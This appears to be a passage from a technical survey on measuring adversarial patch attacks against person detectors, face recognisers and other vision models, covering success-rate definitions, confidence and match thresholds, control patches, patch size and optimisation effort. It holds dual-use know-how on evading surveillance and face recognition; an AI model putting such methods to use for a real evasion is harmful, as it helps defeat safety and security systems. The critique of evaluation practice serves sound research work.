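Suppose a person fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall. Under attack, the detector reports one box over the top 70 rows and another over the bottom 80. Their IoUs with the true box are 0.35 and 0.40, both below the usual limit of 0.5. Both boxes count as wrong and the person counts as missed, so precision and recall fall to zero, even though the two boxes together cover three quarters of the true box. Cao and colleagues show examples from the T-SEA attack in which mAP drops almost to zero although the detector does not completely miss anybody.

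Ordinary ASR has the same weakness. Cao and colleagues write it as 1 − TP / TP′, where TP′ is the number of people to find, and a box with an IoU below 0.5 does not count towards TP. They propose a stricter measure called Practical ASR, which they compute in three steps:

1. A person is hidden if every box the detector reports has an IoU of exactly 0 with that person's true box.
2. An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden.
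3. Practical ASR is the share of images that count as successes, among those in which the detector found at least one person before the attack.

In the test, every person in the image wears the patch. The detector's output on the image without patches again serves as the list of people to find.

Cao and colleagues compared their attack, P3A, with T-SEA. The table gives the results for patches trained and tested on YOLOv3-tiny, averaged over eight datasets that neither attack used for training.

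| Attack | Practical ASR (higher is stronger) | Ordinary ASR (higher is stronger) | mAP (lower is stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 80.09% | 85.28% | 10.83% |
| P3A | 75.34% | 92.09% | 3.21% |

P3A does better on both older measures but worse on the one its inventors proposed. It probably left more people with a misplaced detection box that still overlapped them. Cao and colleagues describe such failures, in which the detector draws one box on the head and another over the patch and the lower body.

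Such reversals between Practical ASR and mAP occur in only six of the 64 pairings of training and test detectors in their main experiment, but in six of 16 comparisons on two datasets of smaller photographs. For patches trained on YOLOv5 and tested on the INRIA photographs with seven other detectors, P3A had the better average mAP (34.16% against 55.73%, where lower is better), but T-SEA had the better Practical ASR (28.41% against 21.65%).

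In some comparisons, the choice of measure changes which attack looks stronger. On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA lowered mAP to 53.39%, while the pattern from *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) lowered it only to 62.86%. But the T-shirt pattern had a Practical ASR of 44.91%, compared with 26.03% for T-SEA. A patch of random noise reached 23.07%, so by this measure T-SEA was hardly better than noise.

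#### Problems with the new measure

Practical ASR is strict about each person but lenient about each image, because one hidden person is enough. If a patch hides each person with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that an image with k people counts as a success is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose a patch has a q = 20% chance of hiding each person, independently of the others, and an attack on an image succeeds if at least one person is hidden. The success rate is then 20% for images of one person, 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% for three people and 89.3% for ten, although the patch is equally good at hiding each person in all three cases.

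The study's results for noise patches suggest that this effect is substantial. Anyone hidden under the strict rule also counts as missed under the ordinary one, so Practical ASR could not exceed ordinary ASR if both counted people. But with noise patches, Practical ASR was higher on seven of the eight detectors (for example, 23.07% against 17.04% on Faster R-CNN), so counting images instead of people must have raised it.

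Crowds can also lower the score. If two people stand close together and the detector finds only one, that person's box may overlap the true box of the other. The missed person then does not count as hidden, even though the detector drew no box for them. Practical ASR can therefore rise or fall with the number and spacing of people in the photographs, so comparing it across datasets is risky.

Cao and colleagues defend the image-level rule because a car that misses one pedestrian in its path is dangerous however many others it detects. They cite a US braking standard that requires a 100% pass rate in its test. This is a good reason to care about single misses, but their formula gives a distant person on the pavement the same weight as one in front of the car. The formula also suits surveillance poorly, since a burglar gains nothing when the camera misses a bystander.

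Researchers can adopt the strict overlap rule without the image-level rule. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) kept the usual success rate but recalculated it with IoU limits of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.01, almost any box that touches the person counts as a detection. The clothing pattern, AdvCaT, still had a consistently high success rate, so misplaced boxes cannot explain its results.

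#### Success over a whole video

In video, the success rate also depends on how results from individual frames are combined. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) reports a non-detection rate, the share of videos in which the detector misses the person in every frame. This is a much stricter measure than a per-frame success rate. If a patch worked in 99% of frames, and each frame were independent, it would hide someone throughout a 100-frame video only 37% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so failures tend to come in runs and the true figure could be higher.

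Cao and colleagues instead measured the longest unbroken period without a detection as a car drove at about 7 km/h towards a pedestrian with a printed patch. The P3A attack hid the pedestrian for 2.30 seconds, compared with 0.40 seconds for the best of three other attacks. For a driver-assistance system, this duration is easier to interpret than a percentage of frames, because a short gap may leave time to brake. The test used one pedestrian, who stood still and faced the camera.

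### Hiding, appearing and altering

Attacks that hide an object need a different measure of success from attacks that create an object or change its label. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* defines three success rates for attacks on the detection of shelf products, one for each type. A hiding attack succeeds when the detector no longer reports the product. A creating (or appearing) attack succeeds when the detector reports a chosen product that is not there. An altering attack succeeds when the detector reports the chosen product in place of the original.

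With printed patches, the average success rates for snacks were 69.1% for hiding, 24.0% for creating and 10.1% for altering. For fruit, they were 77.6%, 44.6% and 10.2%. An altering attack has to meet two conditions to succeed, which partly explains the low rates. Many failed altering attacks still stopped the detector from finding the product, which would have counted as success under the hiding rule.

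Some papers combine hiding and altering in one rate. Hingun and colleagues count a road sign as successfully attacked if the detector misses it or gives it the wrong class. This is reasonable for a stop sign, where either error could be dangerous, but the rate can't be compared with one that counts only missed objects.

Appearing attacks also need a rule about where the false object must be, since detectors make some false detections even without a patch. *DisPatch* (2025) follows the rule of APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches. An attack succeeds if the detector reports at least one wrong box with a confidence over 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.1 with the patch. This overlap requirement is lenient, because a box that contains the whole patch passes even if it is ten times as large as the patch.

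The store study adds a score for the size and position of the box, because an anomaly detector could notice an absurdly small product. Attacks that create false boxes scored only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match with the intended area. When the patch lay on the background instead of a product, the false boxes were usually no larger than the patch.

#### Turning a car into a bus

Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, made a car-bonnet patch that causes a detector to label the car a bus. They had in mind a traffic system that gives priority to public transport. Their loss lowers the "car" score and raises the "bus" score of every candidate box that overlaps the car. It gives more weight to raising the "bus" score, because the box can disappear if the "car" score falls before the "bus" score is high enough.

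A label switch can also be partial. In YOLO, non-maximum suppression removes overlapping boxes only if they share a label, so the detector may report one vehicle as both a car and a bus. Shapira and colleagues call this double detection and report its rate separately. When they selected candidate boxes by current label instead of by overlap during training, the switch rate fell from 94.6% to 55.3% and double detections rose from 12.2% to 42.6%.

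The definitions of the switch rate and the double-detection rate leave it unclear when a double detection counts as a switch. If it never did, the two rates could not add up to more than 100%, but 94.6% and 12.2% add up to 106.8%. If it always did, the switch rate could never be lower than the double-detection rate, but for random pixels on YOLOv3 the rates were 3.1% and 40.6%. A traffic system may respond differently to a vehicle that it detects as both a car and a bus, so it would help to know how often the "car" label disappears completely.

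### Control patches

A control patch has the same size and position as the attack patch but no optimised pattern, like the random noise that Thys and colleagues pasted onto people. A blank control shows the effect of covering part of the target, and random pixels add the effect of visual clutter. An ordinary picture, such as the toaster used by Brown and colleagues, shows whether the picture's content alone is enough to fool the model.

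Shapira and colleagues printed their optimised patch and a control patch of random pixels with the same size and shape. They put each patch on the bonnets of two toy cars, one red and one white, and drove the cars towards a camera by remote control, recording about 80 frames per video. The detector labelled the cars as buses in 95.9% of cases with the optimised patch and 3.7% with the random one. A busy pattern on the bonnet therefore accounts for almost none of the effect. They did not test a picture of the front of a bus, so the experiment cannot show how much better the patch is than an obvious disguise.

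A low control rate is also less impressive for a label switch than for hiding, because random pixels can easily hide an object by covering its distinctive parts but seldom produce one particular wrong label. In the digital tests of the store study, random noise hid 33.6% of snacks from YOLOv5 but caused only 0.1% to be labeled as the chosen product.

The same tests show how much a control can alter the verdict on a hiding attack:

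| Detector (snacks) | Random noise | Optimised patches | Added by the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 33.6% | 90.6–91.1% | about 57 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.7% | 73.7–81.5% | 8–16 points |

The control shows that most of the effect on Faster R-CNN comes from covering the snack with noise. Without the control, the attack would appear to work well on both detectors. The difference in percentage points slightly understates the attack's strength, because noise leaves only 34.3% of snacks for the pattern to hide. If the optimised patches also hid every snack that noise hid, the best one hid 46% of the remaining snacks on Faster R-CNN and 87% on YOLOv5.

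A control has to go through the same test as the attack. When the researchers printed the noise and placed it on real products, YOLOv5 failed to recognise a snack in only four of 150 frames and a fruit in two. The digital control rate of 33.6% would have been far too high as a baseline for the printed test. But this physical control used one snack and one fruit, and other products may be easier to hide.

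Another control guards against counting frames in which the detector fails for unrelated reasons, such as blur. *Adversarial T-shirt!* counts a frame as a success only if the detector misses the person in the patterned shirt and finds someone in normal clothes. This does not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of wearing an unusual shirt. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) addresses that problem by also testing clothes with a random texture.

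### The detector's confidence threshold

A patch often lowers a detector's confidence without removing the box. If the confidence for a person falls from 0.9 to 0.45, whether the attack counts as successful depends on the detection threshold. The person would still count as detected at the 0.25 threshold Shapira and colleagues used, which is the usual default for their detectors, but would count as hidden at the 0.6 threshold used in the visible-thermal clothing study.

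The number of missed objects never falls as the threshold rises, but conditional ASR can, because a higher threshold also removes objects from the group that the detector found before the attack. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), conditional ASR still rose for all six detectors. For YOLO11s, it rose from 67.2% at a threshold of 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7.

The detectors did not all change at the same rate, which affected their ranking. YOLO26s was easier to fool than RT-DETRv2 at a threshold of 0.5, with a conditional ASR of 65.3% against 61.9%. At 0.7 the order had reversed, at 67.9% against 68.6%. The reversal was far larger among open-vocabulary detectors, which look for objects described in words:

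| Confidence threshold | YOLO-World | GDINO-Tiny | GDINO-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 29.3% | 22.5% |
| 0.3 | 18.2% | 63.6% | 54.9% |
| 0.4 | 23.1% | 81.2% | 77.4% |

YOLO-World looks like the weakest of the three detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.1 and by far the strongest at 0.4. A likely reason is that the detectors' scores fall in different parts of the confidence scale, so a threshold that is lenient for one is strict for another. Using the same threshold for all of them is not necessarily fair.

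Hingun and colleagues set each detector's threshold to the value that gives the highest F1 score on clean validation images. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), so this threshold balances false alarms against misses. This is sensible when nobody knows how the system will be used. An operator who worries more about missing people than about false alarms would choose a lower threshold, which would make many attacks look weaker.

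Averaging over thresholds is an alternative. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* reports the mean success rate over confidence thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. It also plots recall against confidence, so readers can look up the result for the threshold they care about. The mean alone is harder to use because it weights thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9 equally, and few systems would discard every box with a confidence below 0.9.

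### The match threshold of a face recogniser

Success against a face verification system depends on a similarity score s and a match threshold τ:

dodging succeeds if s(patched face, own photograph) < τ

impersonation succeeds if s(patched face, target's photograph) > τ

Raising the threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. For example, the average scores for the printed glasses of Pautov and colleagues counted as impersonation at a threshold of 0.30 and as dodging at 0.38.

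*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) measures how the threshold affects dodging. It studies photographs altered to protect privacy rather than worn patches, but the rule for success is the same. A lower false acceptance rate requires a higher threshold. When the permitted rate fell from 10% to 5% and then to 1%, the success rate of MI-FGSM, a gradient attack with momentum, rose from 43.5% to 52.3% and then 74.7%. A stronger attack rose from 89.7% to 98.0% over the same range, so its lead shrank from 46 points to 23. At a threshold where nearly every attack succeeds, the success rate is of little use for comparing attacks.

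Comparisons between dodging and impersonation also depend on the threshold. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) found very high dodging rates with adversarial glasses and concluded that impersonation is harder, as Sharif and colleagues had expected. A lower threshold would narrow the gap by reducing the dodging rate and raising the impersonation rate.

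#### Best accuracy or a fixed false acceptance rate

Xiao and colleagues set the threshold for each of their research models by accuracy. They used 6,000 pairs of photographs, half showing the same person and half showing different people, and chose the value that classified the most pairs correctly. Tong and colleagues fixed the false acceptance rate at 0.001 instead. The two methods can give different thresholds for the same recogniser, as in this invented example:

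| Threshold | Different people accepted | Same person rejected | Accuracy | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 15 of 3,000 | 15 of 3,000 | 99.50% | 0.5% |
| 0.40 | 3 of 3,000 | 60 of 3,000 | 98.95% | 0.1% |

The threshold is 0.30 when set for best accuracy and 0.40 when set for a false acceptance limit of 0.001. Suppose a pair of glasses gives its wearer a similarity of 0.35 to a target. The impersonation succeeds at 0.30 and fails at 0.40. If 0.35 is instead the wearer's similarity to their own photograph, dodging fails at 0.30 and succeeds at 0.40.

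Choosing the threshold by accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally serious, which rarely suits a system that unlocks phones or approves payments, where accepting a stranger is worse than asking the owner to try again. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) makes this argument and recommends examining very low false acceptance rates. Its own attack tests, however, use a threshold of 0.448, set at the equal error rate, where the share of different-person pairs wrongly accepted equals the share of same-person pairs wrongly rejected.

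Setting the threshold by a fixed false acceptance rate is closer to how an operator of such a system would think, but the rate takes more data to estimate. Among 3,000 pairs of different people, a rate of 0.001 means three wrong acceptances, so one or two unusual pairs can shift the threshold noticeably. Researchers testing commercial systems may not have to choose a threshold themselves. *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (2018) uses each system's specified thresholds and allows separate ones for dodging and impersonation. If the two differ, a score between them may count as neither successful dodging nor successful impersonation.

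#### Which photograph to compare with

Dodging results also depend on which photograph the altered picture is compared with. Studies of photo protection usually use the clean version of the same picture, but a real system would normally hold a different photograph of the person. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* tests both, using the average over the person's other photographs for the second comparison. At a false acceptance rate of 10%, MI-FGSM succeeded 43.5% of the time against the same picture and 52.6% against the others, so the usual comparison understated the attack's success. At 1%, the usual comparison overstated it, with 74.7% against the same picture and 67.1% against the others.

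## Patch size and how success depends on it

Larger patches usually do more damage, so a success rate means little without the patch size. Papers give that size in pixels, as a share of the image, as a share of the object, or in centimetres for a physical patch. The same patch can look small by one measure and large by another.

### Converting between the four measures

A patch of 100 by 100 pixels covers 5.78% of a 416 by 416 image, a common input size for YOLO detectors. If a person in that image fills a box 60 pixels wide and 150 tall, the patch covers the box's full width and two thirds of its height. If the box is 150 wide and 400 tall, the patch covers a sixth of it.

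For a printed patch, the size in the photograph depends on the camera and the distance:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a square patch 24 cm wide gives these values:

| Distance | Width in the photograph | Area in the photograph | Share of a person 50 cm wide and 170 cm tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 240 pixels | 57,600 pixels | 6.8% |
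| 3 m | 80 pixels | 6,400 pixels | 6.8% |

When a person wearing a patch moves from 1 m to 3 m away from the camera, the patch covers a ninth as many pixels but the same share of the person. The detector may then shrink the image further. If it reduces a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 416, a patch 80 pixels across shrinks to about 17.

The resolution at which researchers store a pattern is separate from the size of the patch. *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems* (2023) projects a hat pattern of 391 by 221 pixels onto face images of 224 by 224. The pattern has more pixels than the whole image, so its resolution does not show how much of the face it covers. Resolution can still distort a size comparison, because a pattern with more pixels gives the optimiser more values to adjust. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple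 Defense Methods* (2025) avoids this by using 300 by 300 pixels for every patch size.

Even "share of the object" has several meanings. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* normally sets the side of the patch to half the shorter side of the person's box. A 50-pixel patch then covers 12.5% of the box for a standing person (100 by 200 pixels) and 25% for a crouching person (100 by 100). *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes* instead sets the side to a fixed fraction of the box's diagonal. If that fraction is chosen so that the patch covers 12.5% of the standing person's box, it covers only 10% of the crouching person's. *AdvScene* (2026) uses a default of 20% of the target object. On the standing person, the patch would be 63 pixels wide if 20% refers to the box's area, but 40 pixels wide if it refers to the box's height.

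### Two size sweeps on YOLO detectors

Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained universal patches to make YOLOv3 miss every object in a 416 by 416 pixel image. The patches ranged from 20 by 20 to 140 by 140 pixels. Below 60 by 60, the attack success rate (ASR) was at most 50%. At 100 by 100 it passed 90%, and larger patches added little. Much of the rise came as the patch grew from about 2% to 6% of the image area.

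Their white control patch grows with the optimised one, so the score leaves out objects that a larger patch hides merely by covering them:

ASR = average over images of max(0, 1 − N_adv / N_white)

N_adv is the number of objects the detector finds with the optimised patch, and N_white is the number it finds with the white patch. If the detector finds ten objects with the white patch and two with the optimised one, the image scores 0.8. If it finds twelve with the optimised one, the image scores 0 instead of −0.2. Chance differences therefore count only when they favour the attack, which may slightly raise the scores of the weakest patches. Control patches in other colours did not give significantly different results.

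The sweep used only eight test images, so one image can change the average by up to 12.5 points. Randomness in training adds a smaller error. When the researchers trained the same kind of patch ten times with different random seeds and tested it on a much larger set, the success rate varied by up to 3.75%. Neither effect easily explains a rise as large as the one from 50% to 90%, but the exact size at which the rate passes 90% is uncertain. That size also depends on placement, since the patch trained at random positions was weaker at the same size.

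To rule out the effect of covering an object, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, placed the patch in the top left corner and used only photographs in which it did not overlap any object of the class under attack. Each patch was meant to stop YOLOv2 from detecting one class, such as trains. They also removed false boxes on the patch before computing mAP, so any drop had to come from detections of the real objects. The images were again 416 by 416 pixels.

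| Patch | Share of the image | mAP, one patch per image | mAP, universal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76.04% | 76.85% |
| 50 × 50 | 1.44% | 73.77% | 76.47% |
| 75 × 75 | 3.25% | 66.79% | 72.25% |
| 100 × 100 | 5.78% | 55.42% | 56.24% |

White and random-noise patches left mAP at 76.33% and 76.20%, so the drop comes from the optimised pattern.

In both sweeps, very small patches have little effect and success then climbs quickly. Near 100 pixels, the curve for YOLOv3 flattens, while the one for YOLOv2 is still getting steeper. Enlarging the universal patch on YOLOv2 from 50 to 75 pixels lowered mAP by 4.2 points, and enlarging it from 75 to 100 lowered mAP by another 16.0. The increase in area doesn't account for this, because the loss per added percentage point of image area also rose, from 2.3 to 6.3. Saha and colleagues may have measured only the lower part of an S-shaped curve,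 but testing this would require larger patches.

The curves also differ in height. At 100 by 100 pixels, one attack removed over 90% of objects and the other about 27% of mAP. The confidence threshold may explain part of the gap, since it was 0.5 in the first study and only 0.005 in the second. The losses also differed, as Saha and colleagues lowered the class score and Pavlitskaya and colleagues lowered objectness.

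Saha and colleagues' results also show that comparing patches at a single size can mislead. At 100 pixels, per-image and universal patches looked equally strong, each causing a drop of about 20.6 points. At 75 pixels, the per-image patches caused twice the drop (9.3 points against 4.6), and at 50 pixels about six times the drop. The universal patches were tested on half of the photographs, which makes the comparison slightly uneven but is unlikely to explain a gap of this kind.

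### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

*A Unified Evaluation Framework* varied the side of the patch from 0.25 to 1 times the shorter side of the person's box. It tested six detectors and five vision-language models, which return a box in response to a written request, on 331 photographs. It computed the success rate only on photographs in which the model still found the person behind a grey square the same size as the patch. The success rate generally rose with patch size, and the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

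The control could cause some of those exceptions. A plain grey square as wide as the person hides some people from the model, and the count excludes them. The remaining people are the ones the model detects most easily, so the largest patches are tested on the hardest cases.

*TAPDreamer* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, found a much steeper curve. Increasing the patch's area from 3.35% to 3.96% cut the robot's task success from 65.60% to 3.85%. Random patches of the same two sizes had little effect, leaving success at 90.80% and 89.25%. The larger patch was about 9% wider, a difference many papers would not report. Detectors may not have such a sharp threshold. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, quadrupling the area of a fixed-size patch raised attack success by 13 to 23 points on three detectors.

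How much a larger patch helps an attacker also depends on what the patch was optimised against. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested Faster R-CNN with a defence added. Average precision for people stayed above 60% as ordinary patches grew, but dropped quickly as patches optimised with the defence in mind grew. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of defences, the defences located larger patches more easily but protected the detector less well against them.

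### When two curves cross

Here are invented success rates for two attacks at four sizes, given as a share of the person's box:

| Patch area | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 10% |
| 5% | 50% | 45% |
| 10% | 65% | 85% |
| 20% | 75% | 97% |

A would look stronger in a paper that tests only 5% patches, and B would look stronger in one that tests only 10% patches. Comparing attacks by the smallest area that reaches a fixed success rate has a similar problem, because the ranking depends on the rate chosen. For a success rate of 30%, A needs 2% of the box and B needs more. For 95%, B needs no more than 20%, while A doesn't reach that rate at any size in the table. Printing the whole curve is safest because readers can then look up the size they care about.

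Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, attack 1,454 photographs of people, each with its own patch. For the older attacks, they start with a small patch and enlarge it until the detector no longer reports any "person" box that overlaps the target. They summarise the curve of success against patch size with two numbers. The first is the share of photographs in which the attack succeeds with a patch below a given area. The second is the Mean Area Ratio (MAR), the average of patch area divided by object area over all successful attacks. They require an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 95%, so an attack can't get a good average by failing on every difficult photograph.

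The MAR averages the patch sizes needed to hide different people, so a single patch of that size may succeed far less than 95% of the time. Suppose an attack must cover 4% of the box to hide each of five people and 16% to hide each of another five. Its MAR is 10%, but a patch of that size would hide only the first five. Hiding 95% of the people would take a patch of 16%.

On Faster R-CNN, the results included these:

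| Attack | Where the patches go | Success within a 10% area | MAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | Corner of the image | 0% | 96.70% |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | Centre of the person | 6.18% | 18.57% |
| Two stickers | Upper and lower half | 7.35% | 14.72% |
| Two rectangles | Left and right half | 10.66% | 18.41% |
| Four rectangles | One in each quarter | 35.96% | 12.82% |
| LDAP, the new attack | Up to ten places, chosen by the optimiser | 63.61% | 9.36% |

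The two stickers and the two rectangles swap places. The rectangles succeed more often within the 10% limit, yet they need more area on average. This means that their curves must cross. If F(a) is the share of photographs on which an attack succeeds with an area of at most a, then:

MAR = ∫ (1 − F(a)) da

If one attack's curve F were higher than another's at every size, it would have a smaller integral and so a lower MAR. The rectangles have the higher curve at 10% but also the higher MAR, so the stickers must overtake them at some larger area. This reasoning assumes that both averages cover the same photographs, but each may leave out up to 5%. The two MARs differ by more than three points, so those omissions probably don't explain the difference.

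The table also suggests that several small patches can be more effective than one large patch of the same total area. LDAP needed to cover 15.8% of the object with five rectangles, 9.36% with ten and 9.31% with fifteen. A single patch fixed at the centre, with no search for positions, needed to cover 17.70%. But splitting the area does not always help. On the detector SSD, the single central patch of Thys and colleagues needed 7.17% and the four rectangles needed 9.59%. Zhu, Su and colleagues suspect that SSD is more sensitive to the middle of the object.

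Their explanation for DPatch is that a corner patch has to grow until it reaches the person. Saha and colleagues' corner patches lowered mAP without touching their targets, so contact is not always necessary. But those patches left many objects detectable, and hiding a particular person every time is harder.

### Small and large people

A patch that always covers the same share of a person has fewer pixels when the person is far away. Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, therefore split the success rate by the person's height in the image. Their baseline is the method of Thys and colleagues. Their own method adds a filter in the first part of training that steers the patch towards broad shapes, which survive shrinking better than fine detail. On YOLOv3, the detector missed these shares of people:

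| Height of the person | No patch | Random patch | Baseline | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% of the image | 20.69% | 25.01% | 83.03% | 87.21% |
| 30% to 60% | 13.61% | 16.60% | 92.52% | 96.41% |
| Over 60% | 19.26% | 23.62% | 96.98% | 96.75% |

The filter adds about four points for small and medium people, while the baseline is 0.23 points ahead for large ones, a gap too small to show that the baseline is better. The pattern repeats on two other detectors, RetinaNet and YOLOv4, where the filter added 2.6 to 6.0 points for small and medium people and changed the result for large people by less than 0.3. The two methods would therefore score about the same on a test set full of close-up portraits, but the filter would score higher on one full of distant pedestrians.

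If everyone the detector misses without a patch is still missed with one, the baseline's conditional ASR is about 79% for small people, 91% for medium and 96% for large. The gap between small and large people is therefore wider than in the raw rates.

### Equal areas on the face

Sizes are hard to compare across face accessories because researchers report them in different units. Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames took up about 6.5% of the image, whereas Pautov and colleagues give sizes in centimetres. Their glasses measured 16.5 by 6.4 cm, although only the frame and bridge carried the pattern. Their forehead sticker was 14 by 5 cm, or 70 square centimetres, and their nose sticker was 8.4 by 4.2 cm, or about 35 square centimetres. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, cites the small area of eyeglasses as a motive for larger patches and stickers. A respirator-style mask covers far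 more of the face than eyeglass frames do, while a hat sticker sits mostly above the face.

A face mask provides more area for a pattern, but optimised patterns work better near the eyes, and extra area may not make up for a poor position. Pautov and colleagues' printed nose sticker still failed when they made it larger.

Kaznacheev and colleagues tested this more directly by trimming their forehead patch. Removing the lower edge, just above the eyebrows, almost eliminated the effect, while trimming the top made little difference. A narrow band in the lower centre kept most of the attack's strength. Two strips of the same size from the same patch can therefore contribute very different amounts to the attack. Eyeglass frames, similarly, cover little area but lie next to the eyes.

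Shape and position can also depend on each other. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) uses patches of infrared-absorbing ink on the face to fool near-infrared recognisers. Optimising shape and position together gave an average success rate of 83.25%, far higher than optimising either alone. *CAAP* (2026) reports a similar result for palmprint recognisers. Its cross-shaped patch became more effective as its arms grew, at a rate that varied by model, but patches placed at random or in a corner did markedly worse than well-placed ones.

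Patch size may matter less than expected when an attacker can choose the best position for each picture. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tested patches on image classifiers across a grid of 112 by 112 positions. It counted an attack on a picture as successful if any position worked, a generous rule that allows over 12,000 attempts per picture. A 50-pixel patch with the target label "guitar" succeeded on 94% of pictures, and a 10-pixel version, with a twenty-fifth of the area, still succeeded on 71%. The 50-pixel "guitar" patch was the strongest at roughly the best 40% of positions, but a "plate" patch of the same size was the strongest at the remaining 60%.

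Equal area therefore does not guarantee an equal chance of success, so a fair comparison of two face attacks should apply both to the same region of the face. Xiao and colleagues did this when they compared their generative attack with pixel attacks, first on eyeglass frames and then on respirators. They reached the same conclusions for both, so their method's advantage did not depend on the shape of the glasses.

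## Iterations, queries and training effort

Two patches of the same size in the same place can differ in strength because one team optimised its patch for longer. Papers report this effort in several units, and the same number can mean very different amounts of work.

An update, also called an iteration or a gradient step, is one change to the patch. An epoch is one pass through all the training images, and it usually contains many updates because the program processes the images in small batches. Before each update, the program may average over several random transformations of each image. A query is one image sent to the target model to obtain its output. A restart repeats the search from a new starting point, and the attacker keeps the best result. Wall-clock time is how long the attacker must wait, but it depends on the hardware.

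Suppose one team trains a universal patch for 1,000 epochs on 600 images in batches of eight, while another computes a patch for a single photograph in 1,000 iterations. Each of the first team's epochs contains 600 / 8 = 75 updates.

| | Universal patch, 1,000 epochs | One photograph, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the patch | 75,000 | 1,000 |
| Images through the detector | 600,000 | 1,000 |
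| The same with ten random views per image | 6,000,000 | 10,000 |

Published figures differ just as widely. In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained universal patches for 1,000 epochs on 614 photographs in batches of eight, or about 77,000 updates. Xiao and colleagues used 400 updates for each pixel patch and 100 for each generated one. Even the 400 and 100 are hard to compare, because each update of a generated patch also passes through the generator.

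### Success against iterations

Success usually rises quickly at first and then levels off. These invented figures show why the stopping point matters:

| Updates | Attack A, known model | Attack B, known model | Attack B, unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 35% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 80% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 76% | 95% | 30% |

Attack A looks stronger than attack B if both stop after 100 updates, but B looks stronger if both stop after 1,000. Between 1,000 and 10,000 updates, B gains 15 points on the known model and loses 15 on the unseen one, because the patch overfits the known model. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they allowed larger pixel changes, but they report only end points for the number of iterations.

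Liu and colleagues plot the mAP of Faster R-CNN as they train a DPatch with the label "tv". The mAP fell fastest in the first 40,000 iterations and levelled off at about 180,000 according to the text, or 200,000 according to the figure's caption. After 200,000 iterations, mAP was 0.38% for "cow" and 0.98% for "tv", but 24.72% for "bike" and 33.50% for "boat". The classification loss for "bike" was almost zero after about 100,000 iterations, but its bounding-box loss was still high at 200,000. Liu and colleagues stopped there because the detector was already giving wrong results, so it is unclear whether more training would have made the "bike" patch as effective as the "cow" and "tv" patches.

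*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) plots a face recogniser's accuracy against 0 to 300 iterations of the eyeglass attack by Sharif and colleagues. The attack used a learning rate of 20 and a momentum of 0.4, with full access to a network trained to recognise ten people. Most of the curves are for models trained to resist attacks. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, gave little protection beyond about 20 iterations, and even the best of these models fell below 40% accuracy under longer attacks.

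Too few iterations can also hide differences between defences. Wu and colleagues report results for an attack that changes every pixel of the face image by up to 16 out of 255. After seven iterations, one defended model was still right on 31.49% of images and another on 47.87%. After 20 iterations, the figures were 9.57% and 43.62%, widening the gap from 16 to 34 points.

### Step size and schedule

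The number of iterations means little without the step size. Suppose a colour value starts at 0.2, the best value is 0.9, and each update moves it by 0.01. It needs 70 updates to reach 0.9, so a limit of 50 leaves it at 0.7. If the step drops to 0.001 after the first 20 updates, the same 50 updates bring it only to 0.43. A step of 0.1 would reach 0.9 in seven updates, but when the best value lies between two steps, a large step keeps jumping over it. Many schedules therefore start with large steps and shrink them later.

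Researchers often pair fewer iterations with larger steps. To compute rectangular patches for training a defence, Wu and colleagues used either 30 iterations with a step of 8 or 50 iterations with a step of 4. A pixel's steps can add up to 240 in the shorter run and 200 in the longer one, both more than the permitted change of 127.5.

The pixel attacks of Xiao and colleagues move each colour value by 1 out of 255 per update, so 400 updates could cover the whole range, but the total change is limited to 40. For dodging, however, the paper's appendix gives the limit as 255. If the appendix is right, a tighter limit does not explain why the pixel patches did worse at dodging than the generated ones.

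### Baselines that stopped too early

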